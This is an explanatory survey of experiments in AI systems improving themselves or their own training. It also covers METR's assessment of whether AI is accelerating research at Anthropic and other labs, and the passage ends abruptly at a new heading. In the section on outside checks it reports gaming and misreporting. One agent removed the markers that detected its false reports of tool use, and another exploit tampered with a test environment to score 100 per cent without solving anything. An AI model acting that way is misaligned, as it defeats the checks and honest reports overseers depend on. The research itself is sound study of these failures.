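Researchers have built many programs that repeatedly improve part of themselves or part of the process that trains AI systems. The best experiments show that AI can find real improvements without human help, and that some of these improvements carry over to new tasks. There is much weaker evidence that an improved system is better at finding the next improvement, and no experiment has shown sustained returns over many generations.

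### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published a design for a self-improving program, which he called a Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel. The program can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites. It starts with a goal, such as earning as much reward as possible over its lifetime, and with axioms that describe its hardware, its code and its surroundings. While one part of the program works on ordinary tasks, another searches for proofs. The program switches to a new version only after proving that switching now would bring more expected reward than continuing to search.

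If the axioms are correct, this rule prevents the machine from accepting a mediocre rewrite when it should wait for a better one. But the rule doesn't show how many useful rewrites exist or how long the next proof would take, so even a working Gödel machine might stop improving early.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine that does useful work. A proof that a rewrite helps would have to cover everything the rewrite might affect far into the future, and the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Developers can't prove that a new training method will make a language model better at programming, so they try it and measure the result. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also sets a limit in principle. Any consistent, computable set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine might have to skip some helpful rewrites.

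Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, explain that later systems test each change instead of proving that it helps. Testing takes far less work, but a change can pass a test without doing any good.

### Rewriting the program around a fixed model

Most of these systems change the language model's harness, the ordinary software that gives the model instructions, tools and a memory, and leave the model itself unchanged. The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, started with a short program called an improver. Given some code and a way to score it, the improver prompted GPT-4 to write several better versions and returned the highest-scoring one. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code, and scored each new improver by how well the programs it produced solved a test problem.

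Over a few rounds, GPT-4 wrote improvers that used more sophisticated searches, such as keeping several promising candidates at once, and their scores rose. An improver developed on one problem also beat the original on five others, which is good evidence of transfer. On a type of logic puzzle, it scored 75 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the original. But the same procedure made improvers worse when it used the weaker GPT-3.5, so the loop depended on an ability that OpenAI had supplied. Zelikman and colleagues did not call the system full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed.

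The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, started with a simple programming agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, had it rewrite its own code and tested the new version on programming tasks. The archive kept even mediocre versions, because their descendants sometimes performed better. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20 per cent.

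Two control runs help explain the gain. When the original agent made all the changes, progress tapered off quickly and the best result was 39 per cent, which suggests that letting improved agents make the changes helped. Without the archive, the best result was 23 per cent. The experiment assumed that an agent that gets better at fixing software also gets better at improving agents. People had written the rules for choosing which agent to modify, and these stayed fixed. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), a newer system called Hyperagents can also rewrite the agent that makes the improvements.

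Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI tested their system, AIDE², directly on AI research. It proposes changes to the code of a research agent and runs each version on a set of machine learning and programming tasks with the same budget. It keeps a change only if the agent's score improves on data the agent never sees. In an eight-day run, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's commercial agent, the product of two years of human work, scored 0.749.

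The final version also matched or beat Weco's commercial agent on four benchmarks that were not used to choose the changes, including a weather forecasting task unlike any of the original tasks. Some of the gain came from managing the agent's memory better, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter. Because the language models and the budget stayed fixed, the better results came from the new code. However, an earlier version did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks, so progress was not steady.

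### Whether the improver gets better

In the main AIDE² run, Weco's commercial agent proposed all 99 rewrites. The improved agents proposed none, so the run was not fully recursive. To find out whether an improved agent could direct the changes itself, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. The version accepted at step 47 directed 50 further rounds of changes, starting from its own code. In a second set of runs, the commercial agent directed the changes from the same starting point. Each agent had three attempts.

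The average final scores were almost identical, at 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the commercial one. The self-improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 rounds, compared with 40 for the commercial agent, but the runs varied too much to rule out luck. The test also left out the simple agent from before the self-rewriting, so it can't show how much the rewriting improved the agent's skill at making further improvements.

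Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, explain why a rising score isn't enough. Suppose that a loop tries 99 changes that are all useless, and that scores differ only by chance. The first change has a one in two chance of beating the original, the second has a one in three chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is:

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

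AIDE² accepted seven changes in its main run, and two and four in its other two full runs, so these counts alone are weak evidence of progress. Results on outside benchmarks are much stronger evidence because they didn't influence which changes the system kept.

Even a real gain may occur because the system has become easier to improve, rather than because the improver is better. To rule this out, researchers need to give an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget, as in the control described earlier. The Darwin Gödel Machine's control runs don't do this, because each run produced different agents for the improver to work on.

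Few researchers have made this comparison. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies in which researchers described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. In 60 per cent of these, the researchers tested the result on tasks they had not used to select changes. They ran the whole loop at least twice and evaluated the results in only 22 per cent. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, only four compared earlier and later improvers fairly. An AI assistant did most of the classification. In a random sample that people checked, the first two percentages were lower, at 45 and 14 per cent.

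### Improving parts of AI training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves algorithms, while its own search procedure stays largely fixed. People supply a program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini, Google's language model, proposes changes, and the system keeps the most promising versions as starting points for more. One result was a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and *Veritas* (2026) reports that Google now uses such rules in production. Another was a 23 per cent speedup of a piece of low-level code used to train Gemini, which reduced the model's total training time by 1 per cent.

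The second result completes a loop, since Gemini helped make later Gemini models cheaper to train. But the gain is small. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which means AI developers improve it by about 1 per cent every three days. One cycle is also not enough to tell whether the next would bring as large a gain.

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, runs on a single graphics chip. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better. The data, the time limit and the measure of success stay fixed. In about two days, the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these changes cut the time needed to train a larger model to the level of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours.

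The gains also appeared on a larger model, so the agent's better scores were probably not luck. Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand, so the agent also found improvements that an expert had missed. The experiment showed an AI improving AI training, but the small model never replaced the agent as the researcher, and there was no evidence that the result made the next improvement easier to find.

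A-Evolve-Training came closer to running a whole development process. According to the July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues, the system trained a model with 30 billion weights in four rounds over several weeks. It chose the training data and methods, launched the training runs and decided what to keep, all without human intervention. Its result scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000. People had set the goal and the range of options, and the work covered only post-training.

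### Retraining a model on its own output

In a self-training loop, a model produces answers, a check selects the good ones, and the model trains on them, which changes its weights. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had the model do the checking as well. Their version of Meta's Llama 2 wrote several answers to each request, scored each out of five, and was trained to prefer the highest-scoring ones.

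After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of a stronger model 20 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent, with similar gains in both rounds. The model's own ratings also agreed slightly more often with human ratings, which is some evidence of transfer. However, the average answer more than doubled in length. Language models used as judges tend to favour long answers, so the gain in quality may have been smaller than it looked. Two rounds are also too few to show whether the gains would last.

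R-Zero (2025), by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, went further and had the model write its own questions. One copy of a model set mathematical problems and another solved them. The solver's most common answer to each problem was treated as correct and used for training. Test scores rose, but as the problems got harder, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent over three rounds.

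In several of these experiments, the improved system did not make the next improvement:

| System | What changed | Rounds or changes tried | What judged the changes | Did the improved system make the next change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | Improver program | A few | Scores on a test problem | Yes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's code | 80 | Software tests | Yes |
| AIDE², main run | Agent's code | 99 | Scores on hidden data | No |
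| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms and low-level code | One trip through Gemini's training | Automatic scoring | Only indirectly |
| Autoresearch | Training code | About 700 | Prediction of unseen text | No |
| Self-rewarding model | Model's weights | 2 | The model itself | Yes |

Each system that made its own next change altered either its weights or the surrounding program, but not both. None of the six chose its own research goals or trained a leading model from scratch. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey covering robots and simulated agents, similarly found many systems that improve an agent but few that also improve the process of improvement.

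### Why outside checks matter

Every improvement loop needs some way to decide which changes to keep. Chen and colleagues rank the possible checks by how reliable they are:

| Check | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | A program that checks mathematical proofs | Few tasks can be stated this precisely |
| Running the result | Software tests | Tests can miss errors or contain loopholes |
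| A trained judge | A language model that marks answers | The loop can learn to exploit the judge's biases |
| Self-assessment | The model's confidence in its answer | The model may be confident and wrong |

They find that systems using checks near the top of the table have improved more than those using checks near the bottom. They describe this as a pattern in the research, not a measured law. Mathematics and programming may also be easier to improve for other reasons, such as the effort developers have put into them. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counted 55 working loops and found that 53 relied on the top three of five levels of verification. The count shows where people have built working loops, but not how much the checks improved them.

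There is still good reason to expect this pattern, because a loop keeps whatever its check rewards, including the check's mistakes. Suppose a judge gives longer answers higher scores, and that after several rounds a model's answers have gained two points from better quality and ten from extra length. The judge's score would rise by 12 points. A second judge that shares half of this bias would show a rise of seven, so even a test that seems independent would greatly overstate the progress. Chen, Zhu and Zheng mention a case in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the share that were correct stayed the same.

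Chen and colleagues describe four ways in which self-improvement loops fail. In a self-confirming loop, the model that produces the answers also judges them, so it tends to reward the mistakes it is most confident about. A model trained on its own output can suffer model collapse. The model may also set itself a narrower and narrower range of problems, leaving it less to learn. Finally, the model can keep getting better at a goal that is no longer worth pursuing, and nothing inside the loop would reveal this.

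The survey also describes an experiment, Mirror Loop, on how much outside information a loop needs. Language models from three companies went through ten rounds of criticising and revising their own answers. Without an outside check, the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent, and the models mostly reworded what they had already written. A single verification step in the third round was enough to increase the amount of new information again.

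Outside checks don't guarantee success. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues discuss, a model learning to write code received a reliable pass-or-fail signal, but its success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero. Software tests can also have loopholes. *Veritas* describes an exploit that scored 100 per cent on three leading programming benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the agent could tamper with the environment that ran the tests. The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine found that one of their agents had removed the markers they used to detect false reports of tool use, instead of stopping the false reports.

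Some systems have handled this better. A-Evolve-Training detected partway through that its internal scores were reaching record highs while its results on the outside leaderboard were not improving, and began to treat high internal scores as a warning. In the AIDE² experiment, Srikanth and colleagues measured how often agents wrote chip code that looked fast in isolation but gave little benefit in real training. The rate fell from 55 per cent to 32 per cent, although the system had not selected for this reduction. These results show that a loop can become less prone to misleading gains as it improves, but both loops had an outside result or hidden data as a check.

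### How AI compares with human researchers

Tests of AI on research tasks measure how well a model does research, which is one part of recursive self-improvement. They don't use the model's discoveries to build its successor.

In its latest results, published in November 2026, METR reported that models' time horizons on its mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Leading models usually matched or beat, on coding and optimisation tasks, the skilled people METR had tested.

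Models did worse where success depended on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits the ranking of checks, because judgement is hard to score automatically.

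The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's estimates of how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, and the available data could not rule this out.

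METR's pilot experiment *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested how much a newer AI model helps people do research. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, each with a randomly assigned model. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Random assignment makes this better evidence of causation than company-wide figures. But the experiment covered a single task with a clear measure of success, and finishing that task 1.8 times as fast doesn't necessarily make a whole research project 1.8 times as fast.

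In most tests, programming skill is hard to separate from skill at designing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated them by having every participant, human or AI, describe experiments to the same AI programmer, which wrote and ran the code. Each of the eight research tasks had a limit of 40 hours on one chip. The human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at least two attempted each task.

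As mentioned earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, meaning it reached the same score in less than half the computing time. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Efficiency among leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

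The quality of the final results, relative to the experts', showed no such acceleration and doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both findings can be true because, when extra computing time brings only small improvements, a model that does slightly better at every stage can match an expert's final score much earlier. The faster trend would matter a great deal if computing power limits AI research, but it doesn't mean that the discoveries are improving that fast.

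Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 final solutions by AI systems for original ideas. It found no major component that wasn't already in published research. About 1,600 experiments from the best runs contained none either. The human experts' solutions also had no such inventions, so the tasks may not have required them. The AI systems were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. The strongest experts measured this variation at the start, while one leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check.

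Each task also came with a quick and accurate score, which real AI research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score from two models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, although the sample was too small to be sure of the effect. The human experts could see the score, so it is unclear whether hiding it would have reduced their efficiency as much.

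## How much AI speeds up research inside AI companies

AI companies use their own models throughout their research, so their internal records can show whether AI development is speeding up. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Both conclusions are uncertain, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

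### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to assess whether the company's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. It published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

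The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. This is a big advantage over public information, because a company's newest model may be helping its researchers before anyone outside hears of it. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and relied on Anthropic's records and staff.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose afterwards:

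| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |

The 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from other choices, such as which models to include and what to assume about how difficulty varies across tasks. Different assumptions about difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so METR's overall judgement depends heavily on its other evidence. Most of the team agreed with that judgement, and METR said that a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

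Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, if the main analysis is right, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before. The recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 index points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. On this scale, a steady rise in points corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. A single doubling of the yearly rise is therefore a switch to faster exponential growth, whereas an intelligence explosion would need the rate to keep rising.

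The unreleased models make a lasting change in pace look more likely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could be explained by an otherwise steady pace with a one-time jump from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The newer internal models don't fit that explanation, and including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

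### How much of the acceleration was due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80 per cent. It called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share. If the pace had doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR also thought other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

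One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. The interviews point to possible causes but don't measure how much each one contributed.

The public can't see most of the reasons behind METR's 80 per cent. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR wrote that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

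Anthropic did not control METR's methods or conclusions, and METR was free to disclose where a redaction mattered. These safeguards help, but they don't let anyone else repeat the analysis, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

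### Other explanations for the acceleration

Bot Mutiny reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train Anthropic's models, the simplest alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. Growth at the old rate would not explain it either, because it would have contributed to progress both before and after October 2025. Research compute, which lets staff test more ideas, could still have contributed.

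A larger model could also raise scores suddenly even if training compute had grown steadily over the longer term. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a rise 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted the scores quite well. If so, part of the apparent acceleration was a single step up in model size, although progress still became faster afterwards. METR argued against a jump with no lasting change in pace, but a jump combined with faster progress is harder to rule out with so few models. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old pace.

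A third explanation is that Anthropic was late to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't roughly double until late 2025. Each company may therefore have had one speedup from the same technique, at different times.

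This explanation fits the size of Anthropic's acceleration even if AI assistance played no role, and it is compatible with METR's view that factors other than AI mattered a good deal at first. A one-time change in technique should leave scores rising along a new straight line, while growing help from AI should tend to make the line steeper over time. But if ideas were also getting harder to find, growing help from AI might be just enough to keep the line straight.

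The newest score is inconclusive. According to *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December that an internal model had an AECI score of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model. At 29 points a year, the 6.9-point gap equals about three months of progress. A reader who compared the score with Anthropic's recent releases judged it to be on trend.

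Finally, the benchmarks may misrepresent progress. METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look too fast. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison misleading. The mix of tests could also matter. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index includes more programming and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end.

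Both indexes mostly cover well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, but research involves many decisions with no grading scheme. Anthropic's newest models are also harder to tell apart because they are approaching the maximum score on more of the benchmarks. METR says the link between its figures and broader ability is uncertain.

### What Anthropic's risk reports said

Anthropic's published statements had suggested a smaller effect. In April 2026, the company said that the speedup from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. In August, it wrote in a public risk report on its models that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

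METR also read a private version of the August report, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

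The figure of two matters because Anthropic uses it as a threshold in its safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company would cross this threshold if its progress were twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI were a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

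In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. A speedup can therefore be large enough to cross a company's warning threshold before its models pose a high risk.

In May 2026, METR published a more critical review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, citing a staff survey among other evidence. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".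 METR also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

### Why code and staff surveys are poor measures

Estimates of AI's effect at Anthropic vary widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Measure | Period | Size of the increase |
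|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | April to June 2026, compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| Staff survey, own output | March 2026 | 4 times |
| Informal staff polls, own speed | October 2026 | About 12 times |
| METR's main estimate, benchmark progress | Since October 2025 | 1.9 times |

The share of code that AI writes is the least informative of the usual measures. Suppose a programmer who writes 100 useful lines a day starts having AI write another 900 lines of small tools that hardly anyone uses. AI then writes 90 per cent of the code, but the programmer's useful output has barely changed. For this reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code.

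The amount of code written is also an unreliable measure of research speed. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warns that its eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Writing code is only one part of research. A researcher who can prepare an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait a week for the training run, which may not produce a useful result.

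Staff estimates cover more of the job, but people may misunderstand the question or answer it badly. Redwood Research's LessWrong post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would mean AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff had no AI but worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood thought so large a gain was very unlikely and guessed, with low confidence, that the multiplier was about 1.55.

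There is good evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly chose which of their tasks experienced open-source developers could do with AI. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but on average it had made them about 20 per cent slower. They also wrote more code when they could use AI, so counting lines of code would not have revealed the slowdown either.

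The trial is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The developers used much weaker models than those of 2026, and some had little experience with AI tools. According to Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, engineers and researchers in a later METR survey reported that AI made them about twice as productive. He says METR could no longer run the same kind of trial because AI had become so useful that developers did not want to work without it. If developers hold back the tasks where AI would help them most, a trial on the remaining tasks will underestimate the benefit.

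Comparing an older model with a newer one avoids this difficulty, because nobody has to work without AI. METR's later pilot experiment made this comparison and found a clear benefit on a single task. The 2025 trial showed that people's sense of how much AI speeds them up is weak evidence of the actual speedup, so METR gave little weight to the polls in which Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain.

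### From code output to research speed

Kwa used Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to estimate how much more research each person did. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, that the new code was as useful per line as the old, and that AI helped with nothing else. The simplest economic model then gives:

research output = (code output)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

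With eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes a particular relationship between coding and other work. If a researcher can't benefit from more code without also doing more thinking and planning, extra code may be worth little. If code can replace much of the other work, it may be worth a lot. Kwa therefore tried a range of values for how easily one kind of work replaces the other:

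| How easily code replaces other work | Coding speed | Share of time spent coding with AI | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (elasticity 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Easily (elasticity 3) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The answer hardly changes because researchers have to produce eight times as much code in all three cases. If other work is the bottleneck, they will spend much less time coding and more on the other work, so AI must have made them enormously faster at coding. If code is a good substitute for other work, they will spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller gain in speed is enough to produce the same amount.

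The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the new code is as useful as the old. AI may speed up routine code much more than important code, and allowing for this reduces Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a wide margin of error. If the same were true at Anthropic, useful code would have increased about 4.4-fold, and the research gain would be close to twofold.

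Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the increase. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level. It was 5.8 times the old level early in 2026 and eight times in the following quarter. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of this period, so a switch from human to AI style can't explain much of the later growth. People might also write unnecessary code because coding is now easy and fun. Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

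When individual researchers become more productive, the company's research as a whole speeds up by less, because it also needs computing power. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to researcher speed raised to the power 0.55. Under that estimate, making researchers 2.8 times as fast would make the company's research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace of research would require making researchers about 3.5 times as fast. This may explain how Anthropic could see large productivity gains and still report an overall speedup of less than two times.

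Cotra instead starts from the company's progress and estimates how much faster its researchers would need to be to produce it. Anthropic's models improve through both larger training runs and better algorithms. If both contributed equally before, and only algorithms sped up, algorithmic progress would have to triple for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the speedup in algorithmic progress. If labour and research compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, researchers would need to be between four and nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests that researchers might now need to be about ten times as fast.

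That is close to the twelvefold gain in the staff polls, but the match is weak confirmation because errors grow at every step of Cotra's calculation. If progress were only 1.4 times as fast, as in METR's analysis with all developers, the same equal shares would require algorithmic progress to be 1.8 times as fast and researchers to be about 3.2 times as fast, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. Kwa's figure describes spring 2026 and Cotra's describes the autumn, so the true gain may also have grown between them.

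### Evidence from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has reported similar changes in its daily work. In September 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* said the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also said its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. It cautioned that overall progress would probably not speed up as much as coding and experiments had, and that people still chose priorities and judged which results to pursue.

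A November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated how often OpenAI's agents finished research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks for the software that runs models. The researchers who used agents most spent up to $23,000 a day on them.

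These success rates are more useful than a count of lines of code because they measure whether the agent completed the task. But staff choose which tasks to hand over. The success rate will understate progress if they give agents harder tasks as the models improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents fail. OpenAI's heavy spending shows that it expects the agents to be worth the money, but not how much faster its models improve as a result.

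OpenAI also published data on how well its models predict text after pre-training. METR reanalysed the data in November and found that progress had recently accelerated. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, argues that METR should have considered a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI may have struggled to scale up pre-training for about two years, then solved its problems in early 2026, applied the accumulated human research all at once, and used computing power it already had for a series of larger runs. gw did not claim to know this, but thought that any explanation based on AI assistance should have to be more convincing. A similar explanation could apply to any company that releases delayed improvements together.

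Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speedup in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, the company attributed the result to more computing power and organisational investment.

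Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression the next month. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quotes him describing recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two statements may be about different periods, or he may have been using the term loosely for any help AI gives to AI development. The October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers because it was based on a measurement, while his remark came from an interview. The finding also gives a clear example of a company where AI wrote most of the code without measurably speeding up progress.

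### What the company evidence can establish

This evidence bears most directly on causation, one of the five conditions for demonstrating recursive self-improvement. METR's assessment makes it plausible that AI caused much of Anthropic's acceleration, and METR had enough access to rule out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. But Anthropic also hired staff and changed its training methods, and METR had no similar group of researchers working without AI for comparison.

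Evidence on which research tasks AI can do suggests that the self-improvement loop still depends on people. AI writes code, monitors training runs and helps researchers test more ideas. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

Newer models appear to be more useful in real research and not only on benchmarks. This gives some support for transfer, but most of the evidence comes from staff reports and measures of activity. Repetition is harder to establish. Anthropic has used a series of better models to develop their successors, but the public data do not separate each model's contribution from the improvements people would have made anyway.

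The figures provide the least evidence about sustained returns, the condition that gains hold up with computing power fixed, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout the period METR studied. METR found no bottleneck that was already holding back the company's progress, but its detailed analysis is among the redacted material. Researchers have to estimate how quickly improvements get harder and how much AI labour can achieve with a fixed supply of research compute to find out whether the loop could keep accelerating without more chips.

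## Estimates of whether the feedback would sustain itself

Several groups have tried to estimate whether AI that improves AI could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips. The history of AI software suggests that it could if AI did all the research and labour were the only input that mattered. Accounting for the computing power that experiments need often reverses this result. Nobody has good data on how far extra AI labour can make up for a shortage of research compute, so the estimates range from feedback far too weak to sustain itself to feedback that would cause runaway growth within two years.

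### Returns to research in three fields of AI

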